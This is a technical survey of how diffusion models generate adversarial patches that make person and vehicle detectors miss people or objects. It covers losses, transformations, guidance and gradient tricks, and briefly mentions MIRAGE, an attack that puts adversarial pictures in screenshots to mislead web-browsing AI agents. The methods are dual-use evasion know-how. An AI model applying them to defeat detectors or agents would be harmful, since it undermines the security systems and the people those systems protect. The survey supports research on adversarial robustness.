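# Adversarial patches made with diffusion models: how they are steered, how natural they look and how well they work

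## Adversarial patches, GAN patches and diffusion models

An adversarial patch is a picture, usually printed, that makes a computer vision model err on any scene in which it appears. When someone wears the patch on a T-shirt or sticks it to a wall, a model analysing camera footage misses the person behind it or mislabels an object. Much of the research targets person detectors, programs that draw a box around every person in an image, because surveillance systems rely on them. Some researchers treat a patch that hides its wearer as a security flaw, while others present it as a way to keep some privacy from cameras people never agreed to.

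Early patches for hiding people from detectors were garish abstract patterns that bystanders notice at once. A naturalistic patch is an adversarial patch meant to look to people like an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog. Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) made such patches with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a kind of image generator, in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*. In *Diffusion to Confusion*, Lin, Chu and colleagues (2023) replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, the kind of generator used in text-to-image programs such as Stable Diffusion. Other groups have since found different ways to steer a diffusion model towards an attack. They hope to make patches that look more natural than a GAN's, fool at least as many detectors, and still work when printed and filmed.

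### Patches and invisible perturbations

The older kind of adversarial attack changes a whole picture by an amount too small to see. The attacker takes an image $x$, picks a wrong class $\hat{y}$, and looks for an altered image $x'$ to which the classifier $P$ gives that class with the highest possible probability:

$$\max_{x'} \log P(\hat{y}\mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

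The condition keeps every pixel within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, so the picture looks unchanged to a person. But the attacker has to edit the image file after the camera produces it, and the edit suits only that image.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead let pixels change without limit, but only inside a small region, which the patch replaces completely. They optimised the patch over many photographs at once so that a single sticker would work in any scene. In their demonstration, the VGG16 classifier labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. After they put the sticker on the table, it chose "toaster" with 99% confidence. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which fooled the classifiers far less often, so the effect comes from the optimisation and not from what the picture shows.

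Their explanation is that a classifier, which must give one label to an image that may contain several things, learns to pick out the most salient one, and that the patch is more salient to it than any real object. They predicted from this that an object detector, which labels each object separately, would detect a toaster and still detect everything else. Attacks on person detectors avoid this problem by putting the patch on the person.

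Brown and colleagues saw little need for a patch to be inconspicuous. They argued that many systems run without a human checking each input, and that people who do notice the sticker may take it for art. They also tried disguises, including a tie-dye pattern, and the patch kept much of its effectiveness. But Hu and colleagues argue that a conspicuous patch is likely to get its wearer caught before the attack can happen. The disagreement is mostly about the setting, since a guard in a lobby might become suspicious of a patch that would go unnoticed on an unattended camera feed.

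### Training a patch against a person detector

The standard method comes from *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), which hid people from a detector by having them hold a square cardboard patch about 40 cm across. Earlier attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike. People differ in clothing, build and pose, so Thys and colleagues optimised their patch on photographs of many different people. The photographs came from INRIA Person, a pedestrian dataset that nearly all later work on naturalistic patches also uses, with 614 images for training and 288 for testing. The people in it appear at very different distances, and according to Hu and colleagues, one person's box covers between 0.2% and 45% of the image.

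Thys and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, one of the YOLO family of fast object detectors. YOLOv2 divides an image into a coarse grid and makes five predictions for each cell. Each prediction consists of a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class of object, such as "person". An image of 416 by 416 pixels gives a 13 by 13 grid and therefore 845 predictions, and the detector keeps those with high scores.

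Training is a loop. The researchers first run the detector over the untouched photographs to find out where it sees people, which also spares them any labelling by hand. They paste the current patch at a fixed position inside each box. Yan, Zou and colleagues, in *Diff-NAT*, a diffusion method from 2026, write this step as

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + P \odot M$$

where $I$ is the photograph, $P$ the patch, and $M$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch goes and 0 elsewhere. Next they run the detector on the pasted image $I'$ and compute how strongly it still reports a person. Since every operation in the chain is differentiable, they can work backwards from that number to the patch and find out how a small change in each of its pixels would lower it. They change the pixels accordingly and start again. The detector's own weights stay frozen throughout; only the patch changes.

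A patch trained on perfectly flat, well-lit pastes would fail in front of a camera. The remedy has the name expectation over transformation, and Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced it after others had found that adversarial images often stop working when somebody rotates them slightly or photographs them from another angle. Instead of optimising the attack for one view, they optimised its average over a whole distribution of views. In the form that Brown and colleagues gave it for patches, the objective is

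$$\max_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\left[\log P_{\text{model}}(\hat{y} \mid A(P, x, l, t))\right]$$

where $A$ transforms the patch by $t$ (a rotation, say) and pastes it on image $x$ at location $l$. Nobody computes the average exactly. At each step of the loop the program draws a few random transformations and uses those. Thys and colleagues rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees either way, changed its size, brightness and contrast, and added noise.

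The method works well. Athalye and colleagues used it to optimise the shell pattern of a 3D-printed turtle, which a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from various viewpoints. But the wider the range of conditions an attack must survive, the more strongly it has to alter the picture.

What remains is the number that the loop lowers. Hu and colleagues, Lin and colleagues and Yan and colleagues all use the same one:

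$$L_{\text{det}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\left[D^{\,j}_{\text{obj}}(I'_i)\; D^{\,j}_{\text{cls}}(I'_i)\right]$$

The loss is the highest product of objectness and "person" score among the detector's guesses $j$ for each image, averaged over the $N$ images in a batch. Minimizing it makes the most confident person detection disappear or changes its class. Once that detection's product falls below another's, the optimization lowers the new highest one.

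Multiplying the two scores is not obviously the best choice. In a comparison by Thys and colleagues, the detector still found 39% of people with a patch optimised to lower the product, but only 26% with one optimised to lower objectness alone. They also found that a patch optimised against the class score tends to end up resembling another class. One of theirs looked like a teddy bear and was detected as one, and they expected such a patch to transfer badly to detectors that have no teddy bear class. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a later loss that also displaces the boxes and disrupts the final step, in which the detector discards overlapping ones. The diffusion methods have mostly kept the product, which at least makes their results easier to compare with those of the GAN patch.

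The usual second term is total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{i,j}\sqrt{q_{ij}^2 + r_{ij}^2}$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the difference in value between the patch's pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ and the pixel below it, and $r_{ij}$ is the difference between the same pixel and the one to its right. Hu and colleagues minimise $L_{\text{det}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{tv}}$, where the total variation $L_{\text{tv}}$ is small for a smooth picture and large for a speckled one. Thys and colleagues also used a term that penalised colours a printer cannot reproduce.

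### How researchers score a patch

A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the user sets the threshold a box must reach to count as a detection. Raising the threshold gives fewer false alarms (higher precision) but misses more people (lower recall). Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall over all thresholds. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over classes. When "person" is the only class tested, the two are equal, and papers on patches use both names. A lower score means a stronger attack.

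Hu and colleagues, following Thys and colleagues, compute the score by comparing the detector's output on patched images with its own output on the same images without a patch, rather than with boxes drawn by humans. Every detector therefore scores 100% on clean images, which makes the damage easy to compare across models. People whom the detector misses even without a patch are not counted.

The top of this scale is misleading, though, because covering part of a person with anything makes detection harder. Hu and colleagues tested a plain grey square, which lowered the mAP of six detectors to between 62% and 74%. A patch that lowers mAP to 65% therefore gains almost nothing from its adversarial pattern. Meaningful differences between attacks begin somewhere below 60%.

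The other common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of targets on which the attack works, so a higher rate means a stronger attack. Brown and colleagues counted a success when the classifier assigned a test image to the chosen class, and they computed each rate from 400 images with the patch at a random place. Against a person detector, an attack normally succeeds when no box with enough confidence remains on the person. ASR therefore depends on one confidence threshold, while AP takes all thresholds into account, so the two measures can rank the same two patches differently. Some papers instead report recall, the share of people still found. At a fixed threshold, ASR is roughly one minus recall, so the 26% recall of Thys and colleagues means that about 74% of the alarms no longer went off.

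Results also depend on which model is used to test the patch. In a white-box attack, researchers test the patch on the same model they optimised it against, while in a transfer attack they test it on a different one. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) describes the threat model that most of this work assumes, with some variation, in which the attacker knows everything about one detector while making the patch and hopes it will work on others whose internals are unknown. Transfer is the harder test and the more relevant one for anyone worried about real cameras. Thys and colleagues acknowledged that their patch did not transfer well to detectors with a completely different architecture.

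### Noise-like patches and the GAN patch

Researchers optimise a noise-like patch pixel by pixel, without requiring it to look natural. The standard example is the patch of Thys and colleagues, which starts out as random pixels. Nothing in the loss pushes it towards a recognisable picture, since total variation only smooths out speckle, and a smooth patch can still be garish. Lin and colleagues argue that such patches have to stand out because they cover only a small part of the scene, so they must change their pixels far more than a perturbation spread over the whole image to disturb the detector as much. Yan and colleagues describe the result as conspicuous, high-contrast texture. The paper on the 2026 pedestrian-detector attack with the wider loss still lists naturalness among its limitations, even though the attack has a term meant to blend the patch into clothing.

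To address this, Hu and colleagues limited the loop's search to pictures that a GAN can generate. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into a picture and learns to fool the discriminator, which learns to tell such pictures from real photographs. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and almost any typical random vector $v$ gives a plausible picture $G(v)$. Hu and colleagues took a trained generator, set the patch to $P = G(v)$, and ran the loop described above, except that the correction travels back through the detector and then through the generator, and changes $v$ instead of the pixels.

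Their main experiments used BigGAN with its class input fixed to "dog". It generates 128 by 128 pixel images from 120 random numbers. A noise-like patch of that size has 49,152 freely adjustable colour values, so making the GAN patch look like a dog removes nearly all of that freedom.

Even 120 numbers can lead the search astray, because the generator only learned to make good pictures from vectors like those it met in training, whose entries came from a standard normal distribution. To keep the search near that region, Hu and colleagues clip every entry after each update:

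$$v \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(v - \eta\,\nabla_{v} L,\; -\tau,\; \tau\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\tau$ is the bound. A smaller $\tau$ keeps the picture more realistic but restricts the attack more. The default was 50, which is loose, since an entry drawn from a standard normal distribution hardly ever exceeds 4.

They consider the trade-off between natural looks and attack strength inevitable. Detectors train on huge collections of photographs and learn to ignore natural variation, so the more a patch resembles an ordinary photograph, the less it can disrupt detection. This is plausible but leaves open how much strength a patch must lose. From the same evidence, Yan and colleagues conclude that earlier naturalistic methods are weak because each searches too narrow a range of natural images, limited to a single style, source image or category such as "dog". If they are right,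 a generator with a wider range should produce patches that are both natural and strong, which is the hope behind much of the case for diffusion models.

Later authors see the GAN itself as the main weakness of the GAN patch. Lin and colleagues complain that getting a satisfactory picture takes laborious tuning, and that GANs suffer from mode collapse, a training failure in which the generator covers only part of the variety in its data and keeps producing similar pictures. This criticism applies to GANs in general. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work on which Stable Diffusion is based, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) likewise say that the good results of GANs are mostly confined to data of limited variability, and that diffusion models do not show mode collapse. However, Hu and colleagues could switch BigGAN from dogs to penguins or peacocks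 and still get working patches, so the variety was not negligible.

Hu and colleagues also tested patches under all their transformations together, including occlusion and blur. The detector's mAP was 63% for a patch trained without any of the transformations and 60% for one trained with all of them. On the scale above, both results are close to no attack. Training with the transformations barely helped, though it should have made a large difference. Hu and colleagues suspected that the GAN's input space might be too limited to contain a patch that works under all of them. They also found that people could still tell the GAN's pictures from real photographs, and hoped that better generators would close the gap.

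### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and generates pictures by removing noise from an image that contains nothing else. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method its usual form. They begin with the opposite process. Take a training image $x_0$ and add a little Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) many times over, $T = 1000$ times in their experiments. There is no need to go through the steps one at a time, because a single formula gives the result after any number $t$ of them:

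$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The noisy image is a weighted mixture of the original and fresh noise $\epsilon$. The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, on a schedule fixed in advance. With the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the original has a weight of about 0.28 halfway through and 0.006 at the end, when the image is practically all noise. One way to make a patch is to use this formula to add noise to a finished picture, stopping part of the way, and then let the model redraw it.

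A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ then learns to look at a noisy image and predict the noise in it. Its training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, noise levels and draws of noise:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right]$$

Diffusion models avoid the unstable training of GANs because they are not trained against a second network. They generate an image by starting from pure noise $x_T$ and gradually removing the predicted noise.

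The original procedure for this has two features that are awkward for an attacker. It runs the network a thousand times per picture, and it mixes in fresh random noise at every step, so the same start never gives the same picture twice. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed both with a different way of stepping, DDIM sampling, which needs no retraining. Each step first estimates the clean image by solving the noising formula for $x_0$:

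$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

It then adds noise back, slightly less than before, and uses the noise just predicted instead of a new random draw:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_{t-1}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

With nothing random left, the starting noise fully determines the picture. The steps can also skip most of the thousand noise levels, which let Song and colleagues make good pictures 10 to 50 times faster. Skipping steps helps even more with patches, because the correction from the detector has to travel back through every denoising step, and each step uses more memory and time. Yan and colleagues generate with 50 steps, and Lin and colleagues use only three in each round of their loop.

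A deterministic denoising process can also run backwards. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) defines DDIM inversion as starting from a clean picture and working out the noisy input that corresponds to it. Altering that input and denoising it again produces an edited version of the same picture. Methods that turn a chosen photograph into a patch depend on this.

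Stable Diffusion does not work on pixels. Rombach and colleagues observed that most of the information in an image file describes detail too fine for people to notice, and that a diffusion model spends most of its computation on it. They first train an encoder $\mathcal{E}$, which compresses an image $x$ into a smaller array of numbers $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$, the latent, and a decoder $\mathcal{D}$, which turns the latent back into an image:

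$$z = \mathcal{E}(x), \qquad x \approx \mathcal{D}(z)$$

If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 32 by 32. In latent diffusion, all noising and denoising is done on latents, using the formulas above with $z$ in place of $x$, and the decoder runs once at the end. All of the patch methods built on Stable Diffusion work this way, so their starting noise is a random latent $z_T$.

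The prompt enters through the noise predictor. A text encoder converts the words into a set of vectors, the text embedding $c$, and the network receives it as an extra input, so that its prediction becomes $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$. Inside the network the two meet in layers of cross-attention:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from the latent, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text embedding, and $d$ is the length of a key. Each region of the image gets its own weighted mixture of the prompt's vectors, so the words "a dog" can affect one part of the image more than another.

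Conditioning alone makes pictures that follow the prompt rather loosely. An early remedy, classifier guidance, trained a separate image classifier and used its gradient to push each denoising step towards the wanted class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, pointed out that this looks a good deal like an adversarial attack on the classifier, and found a way to do without one. During training they occasionally replace the condition with an empty one, written $\varnothing$, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with and without it. When generating, they run the network both ways and exaggerate the difference:

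$$\tilde{\epsilon} = (1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)$$

A larger $w$ moves each step further towards pictures that fit the prompt and away from pictures in general. Text-to-image programs use the vectors of an empty prompt as the unconditional embedding $\varnothing$, which an attacker can adjust.

Many papers write the same rule in another form, which *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives as

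$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing) + s\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

The two agree when $s = 1 + w$. Yan and colleagues use a guidance scale of $s = 7.5$, which corresponds to $w = 6.5$. Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance improves individual pictures but reduces the variety among them. This slightly complicates the argument from variety, because a patch search under strong guidance gets cleaner pictures from a narrower range than the diffusion model could otherwise produce.

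## What it means to guide a diffusion model with an attack

Researchers who make patches with diffusion models often write that a detector "guides" the model, but they use the word for two different procedures. In the strict sense, the attacker adds a gradient from the attacked model to the denoising steps, which steers the picture towards the attack within a single run. In the loose sense, the attacker leaves the denoising steps unchanged and instead generates a complete picture, measures how well it fools the detector, changes the diffusion model's input (usually the noise) and generates again, often hundreds of times. Alotaibi and Ahmed's taxonomy also separates attacks that perturb the latent of a frozen diffusion model from attacks that steer its sampling with score or classifier guidance.

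Most patch methods guide the diffusion model only in the loose sense. Backpropagating the detector's gradient exactly through every denoising step can take more memory than a graphics card has.

### A gradient at every denoising step

Strict guidance grew out of classifier guidance, which rests on Bayes' rule. If $p(x_t)$ is the distribution of noisy images at level $t$, and the user wants images of class $y$, then $p(x_t \mid y)$ is proportional to $p(y \mid x_t)\,p(x_t)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x_t$ gives

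$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid y) = \nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t) + \nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The diffusion model already supplies $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t)$, the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable. It equals the predicted noise times a negative factor, $-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, which makes sense, since removing noise makes an image more probable. A classifier supplies $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$. Putting the two together, with a strength $s$ that the user can turn up, amounts to correcting the noise prediction:

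$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - s\,\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid x_t)$$

The sampler then uses $\hat\epsilon$ wherever it would have used $\epsilon_\theta$.

To turn this into an attack, replace the helpful classifier with the victim and the wanted class with a wrong one. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, did this to image classifiers. They keep the diffusion model conditioned on the true class, say "mushroom", through classifier-free guidance, and after each denoising step they push the image towards the wrong label $y_a$:

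$$x^*_{t-1} = x_{t-1} + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1})$$

Here $p_f$ is the victim's probability and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the random noise that the original sampler adds at that step. (DDIM sampling adds none, so the push would vanish, and Dai and colleagues give a separate version of the algorithm for it.)

They argue that this suits diffusion models better than GANs. An attack on a GAN makes one strong change to a short input vector, which often produces a distorted picture or one that actually shows the target class. The attack success rate counts both as successes. An attack on a diffusion model can instead make many changes, each too small to notice.

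But the victim wasn't trained on noisy images either, so its gradient on $x_{t-1}$ may be poor. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, give the victim the clean image that DDIM estimates at each step. They also raise the more serious problem that tiny perturbations to almost any natural image can fool an ordinary classifier, and the classifier's gradient tends to lead to the nearest of these. When they generated the same picture with and without AdvDiff's guidance, the two versions differed by little more than a conventional invisible perturbation. The attack also transferred badly. In their experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5, images guided this way against the classifier ResNet-50 fooled it 99.6% of the time, but fooled eight other classifiers only 26% to 35% of the time.

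One of their two main remedies is to average the victim's output over several transformed copies of the estimated image, which cancels much of the fine perturbation. The other is to mix a prompt naming both classes into the guidance, so that visible features of the wrong class appear. With both, the error rate on the other eight classifiers rose to between 37% and 60%, while ResNet-50's was still 97%. The transformations account for a good part of this increase, since the average over all nine classifiers fell from 57% to 49% without them.

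Collins and colleagues also tested how hard to push. They generated 50 images at each of four guidance strengths against each of three classifiers, with these white-box success rates:

| Guidance strength $s$ | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 46% | 30% |
| 50 | 62% | 70% | 38% |
| 100 | 86% | 94% | 52% |
| 200 | 96% | 96% | 86% |

Picture quality, by contrast, got worse. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and should be low, rose from 234 to 319 for the ResNet-50 attacks. Only the trend means much here, because with 50 images each one counts for two percentage points, and the distance depends heavily on sample size (it was 66.5 in the main experiment, which used 2,000 images).

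The high success rates at $s=200$ are also somewhat suspect. Images made against ViT-H at that strength fooled the eight other classifiers 70% to 82% of the time, almost as often as they fooled ViT-H itself. Collins and colleagues report visible artefacts in their targeted attacks on ViT-H and say that these inflate the success rate. A spoiled picture would fool the other classifiers too. No single strength is best in every case. Collins and colleagues tuned $s$ by hand for each classifier, raising it until the attack began to work, and they normalise the gradient to length one, so their 200 can't be compared directly with AdvDiff's values.

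The timing of the push matters as well as its strength. *ScoreAdv* (2025) applies it at every step, but Collins and colleagues wait until the noise level has fallen from 1000 to 700. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026), an attack on models that label laser scans, also does not push during the early steps, so that the diffusion model can lay out the scene first.

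### Treating the sampler as a function

Because DDIM sampling is deterministic, an attacker can write the finished patch as $P = G(z_T, c, \varnothing)$ and forget for the moment that $G$ contains dozens of denoising steps. Loose guidance then means solving

$$\min_{z_T}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(I_i,\;G(z_T,c,\varnothing)\big)$$

where $L$ is the detection loss on photograph $I_i$ with the patch pasted in. This is the training loop of the GAN patch with a different generator. The methods differ mainly in which input they change. Lin and colleagues change the latent of a patch to which they have added noise. Miao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AdvLogo*, change the starting noise and the unconditional embedding, and Wang, Ma and Jiang (2024), in *BadPatch*, change a latent recovered from a picture of the attacker's choice.

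Patch makers prefer this, possibly because a patch must work on many scenes. AdvDiff needs one image to fool one classifier, so each denoising step has a single clear gradient to follow. The loss of a patch is an average over hundreds of photographs, and one sampling run has no obvious place to compute it.

This reason looks weaker on inspection, because at each step the attacker could decode the estimated clean patch, paste it into a batch of photographs and average the detector's gradients. Collins and colleagues already do a small version of this with their transformed copies. It would not take prohibitively long either. Lin and colleagues sum the detector's gradients over all 614 training photographs of INRIA Person for every update of their patch, and they process about 31 photographs a second, including the diffusion steps. At that speed, averaging over all the photographs takes about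 20 seconds, so doing it at each of 50 denoising steps would take about 17 minutes.

It seems more likely that one run offers too few chances to correct the picture. The run passes each noise level once. Early on, while the layout can still change, the estimated patch is so blurred that the detector's response to it is a poor guide to its response to the finished patch. By the time the estimate is sharp, the layout has settled. A loose method evaluates the finished patch and can go back to the beginning. Wang and colleagues allow up to 200 passes through the INRIA photographs in batches of 32, or about 4,000 updates, whereas a 50-step run allows 50.

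Attackers who need to fool a model on only one image face the same limit. AdvDiff, by Dai and colleagues, repeats the whole run several times. Between runs, it adds the gradient of the final classification to the starting noise, so it guides in both senses. Collins and colleagues start again with stronger guidance whenever an attempt fails. *MIRAGE* (2026) attacks AI agents that browse the web, using a picture inside a screenshot as the patch. It guides each denoising step and also updates the starting latent between runs.

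None of these papers compares a purely strict patch method with a purely loose one. The closest evidence comes from *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which attacks classifiers by starting from a photograph and optimising its latent over repeated runs. Adding a push at each of the last ten denoising steps raised the success rate from 48% to 55% on classifiers the attack had not been optimised against. So the two kinds of guidance can work together, at least on single images.

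### Where AdvDenoise belongs

Li, Wang and Li (2024), in *AdvDenoise*, seem at first to offer the missing case, a patch method with strict guidance. They attack vehicle detectors in a driving simulator. They begin with a patch that already works, because they noticed that other effective patches tend to lie close to it, and then add noise to it and remove the noise again to produce a whole set of variants. The detector's gradient appears inside the steps in both directions. When removing noise, they draw each new patch from a Gaussian distribution with variance $\beta$ and mean

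$$\mu_r = \sqrt{1-\beta}\,\Big(x^{(i)} + \alpha\,\nabla_x L\big(D(x^{(i)}\oplus x'^{(i)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

where $x^{(i)}$ is the current patch, $x'^{(i)}$ its noisy counterpart, $D$ the detector and $\oplus$ the operation of laying one image over another.

The position of the gradient makes this strict guidance, but the formula contains no $\epsilon_\theta$ or other learned prediction of the noise, so the model supposedly being guided is missing from the equations. As printed, the "denoising" step shrinks the patch slightly, moves it in the direction that increases the detector's error, and adds fresh noise, just as the noising step does. This is gradient ascent with added noise, and nothing in it would pull the patch towards natural pictures. Li and colleagues describe the method throughout as using a diffusion model, so their program may contain a step that the equations omit. They also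 say that the method needs more rigorous mathematical analysis.

Their experiments do show the same trade-off as NatADiff's. As they raised the guidance scale from 1 to 10, the attack success rate rose from 58% to 85%, while the structural similarity between the patch and the clean image (1 means identical) fell from 0.90 to 0.39. At a scale of 6, the success rate had already reached 82%, with a similarity of 0.66. Raising the scale from 6 to 10 added three percentage points of success and reduced similarity by 0.27.

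They stress the method's speed. It took 210 hours to make 100 patches, while AdvShadow, a rival method that scored better on both success and similarity, took 405. A single patch took 3.7 hours, compared with 4.1 for AdvShadow. The method is therefore mostly useful to someone who wants many variants of one patch.

### Getting the gradient back through the run

Strict guidance is light on memory, because the gradient at each step passes through the victim and at most one call of the noise predictor (plus the decoder, in a latent diffusion model). Loose guidance needs the derivative of the finished patch with respect to the starting latent, which the chain rule breaks into one factor per denoising step:

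$$\nabla_{z_T}L = \nabla_{z_0}L\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial z_1}\cdot\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_2}\cdots\frac{\partial z_{T-1}}{\partial z_T}$$

To see what a factor contains, collect the terms of the DDIM step into $z_{t-1} = a_t z_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)$, with

$$a_t = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}},\qquad b_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}} - a_t\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

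Each factor is then

$$\frac{\partial z_{t-1}}{\partial z_t} = a_t I + b_t\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\partial z_t}$$

The numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$ come directly from the noise schedule and need no extra computation. The derivative of the network is the demanding part, because the program must keep the network's intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them, with a separate set for every denoising step. Lin and colleagues estimate that Stable Diffusion and the detector together take $4.1N + 6.2$ gigabytes of memory for $N$ steps. That is 18.5 gigabytes for three steps, 26.7 for five and 211 for 50, so even five steps are too many for the 24-gigabyte consumer card they have in mind.

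#### Few steps, or the same steps twice

The obvious solution is to denoise in only a few steps and backpropagate through all of them. This gives the exact gradient for the sampler used, but having so few steps makes the images cruder. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses a single step. It estimates the clean image from one call of the network and passes that estimate to the detector.

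Jiang and colleagues use gradient checkpointing in one version of their attack, which discards most of the intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass. This keeps the gradient exact and saves memory but takes more time, and they still limited themselves to ten steps.

#### The adjoint method

Lin and colleagues found a way to keep every network derivative without storing the whole run. As its steps get smaller, DDIM sampling approaches a differential equation, $dx/dt = f_\theta(x_t,t)$. Write $\lambda_t = dL/dx_t$ for the gradient of the loss at noise level $t$. This quantity, the adjoint, obeys an equation of its own:

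$$\frac{d\lambda_t}{dt} = -\lambda_t\,\frac{\partial f_\theta(x_t,t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The program starts with $\lambda_0$, the gradient at the finished latent, and follows the equation back to the noise level where generation began. It needs the network's derivative at only one point at a time and can discard it before moving on, so memory use stays the same however many steps there are. Lin and colleagues measured 2.9 gigabytes for the diffusion part and 5.0 for the detector with 16 photographs at a time. The equation is exact for infinitely small steps, but they solve it with Euler's method, the simplest numerical scheme, and over a handful of coarse steps the result may not exactly match the sampler's derivative.

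The method saves memory but not time, and the passes through the diffusion model were slow. Lin and colleagues noticed that the patch depends on its latent in the same way for every photograph. They therefore add up the detector's gradients with respect to the finished patch over the whole training set, then send the sum back through the diffusion model once. This raised the speed from 1 photograph a second to 31.

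#### Treating later noise predictions as constants

Miao and colleagues save memory by dropping part of the derivative. They let the network's prediction at the first denoising step depend on the starting noise, as it really does, but pretend that all later predictions are fixed numbers. Each later factor then reduces to $a_t$, and most of the square roots cancel when multiplied:

$$\nabla_{z_T}L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{T-1}}}\;\nabla_{z_0}L\left(a_T I + b_T\,\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(z_T,T)}{\partial z_T}\right)$$

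The gradient contains only one network derivative, so computing it for 20 diffusion steps takes about as much memory as for one. After each update, the method runs the network again at every step, so the patch is always an actual output of the diffusion model and only the gradient is approximate.

Keeping that one derivative is necessary for what they want to do. The unconditional embedding influences the picture only through the noise predictor, so dropping the network's derivative everywhere would give it a gradient of exactly zero, and it would never change. (In their printed formulas the coefficient $b_t$ comes out as the square root of a negative number. The slip probably did not affect their results if, as is usual, software differentiated the sampler directly.)

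#### Skipping the network's derivative

Wang and colleagues also drop the last network derivative. Storing the gradients for their 25 denoising steps could overflow memory, so they use a shortcut from *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023). Chen and colleagues alter the content of a photograph until classifiers misclassify it. They first find the latent that corresponds to the photograph, then optimise it through Stable Diffusion, much as a loose patch method does, but for one image at a time.

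With every network derivative gone, only the $a_t$ remain. Take three denoising steps with cumulative alphas $\bar\alpha_1 = 0.9$, $\bar\alpha_2 = 0.6$ and $\bar\alpha_3 = 0.3$, and $\bar\alpha_0 = 1$ for the clean latent. The product is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.9}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{0.9}{0.6}}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{0.6}{0.3}} = 1.05\times1.22\times1.41 \approx 1.83$$

The 0.9 and the 0.6 cancel, which leaves $1/\sqrt{0.3}$. The same happens with any number of steps, so the whole chain collapses to

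$$\nabla_{z_T}L \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_T}}\;\nabla_{z_0}L$$

The approximate gradient at the starting latent is the gradient at the final latent times a constant. AdvDiff's update between runs has the same form. It adds the gradient at the finished image, times a constant, to the starting noise, although Dai and colleagues derive this update differently.

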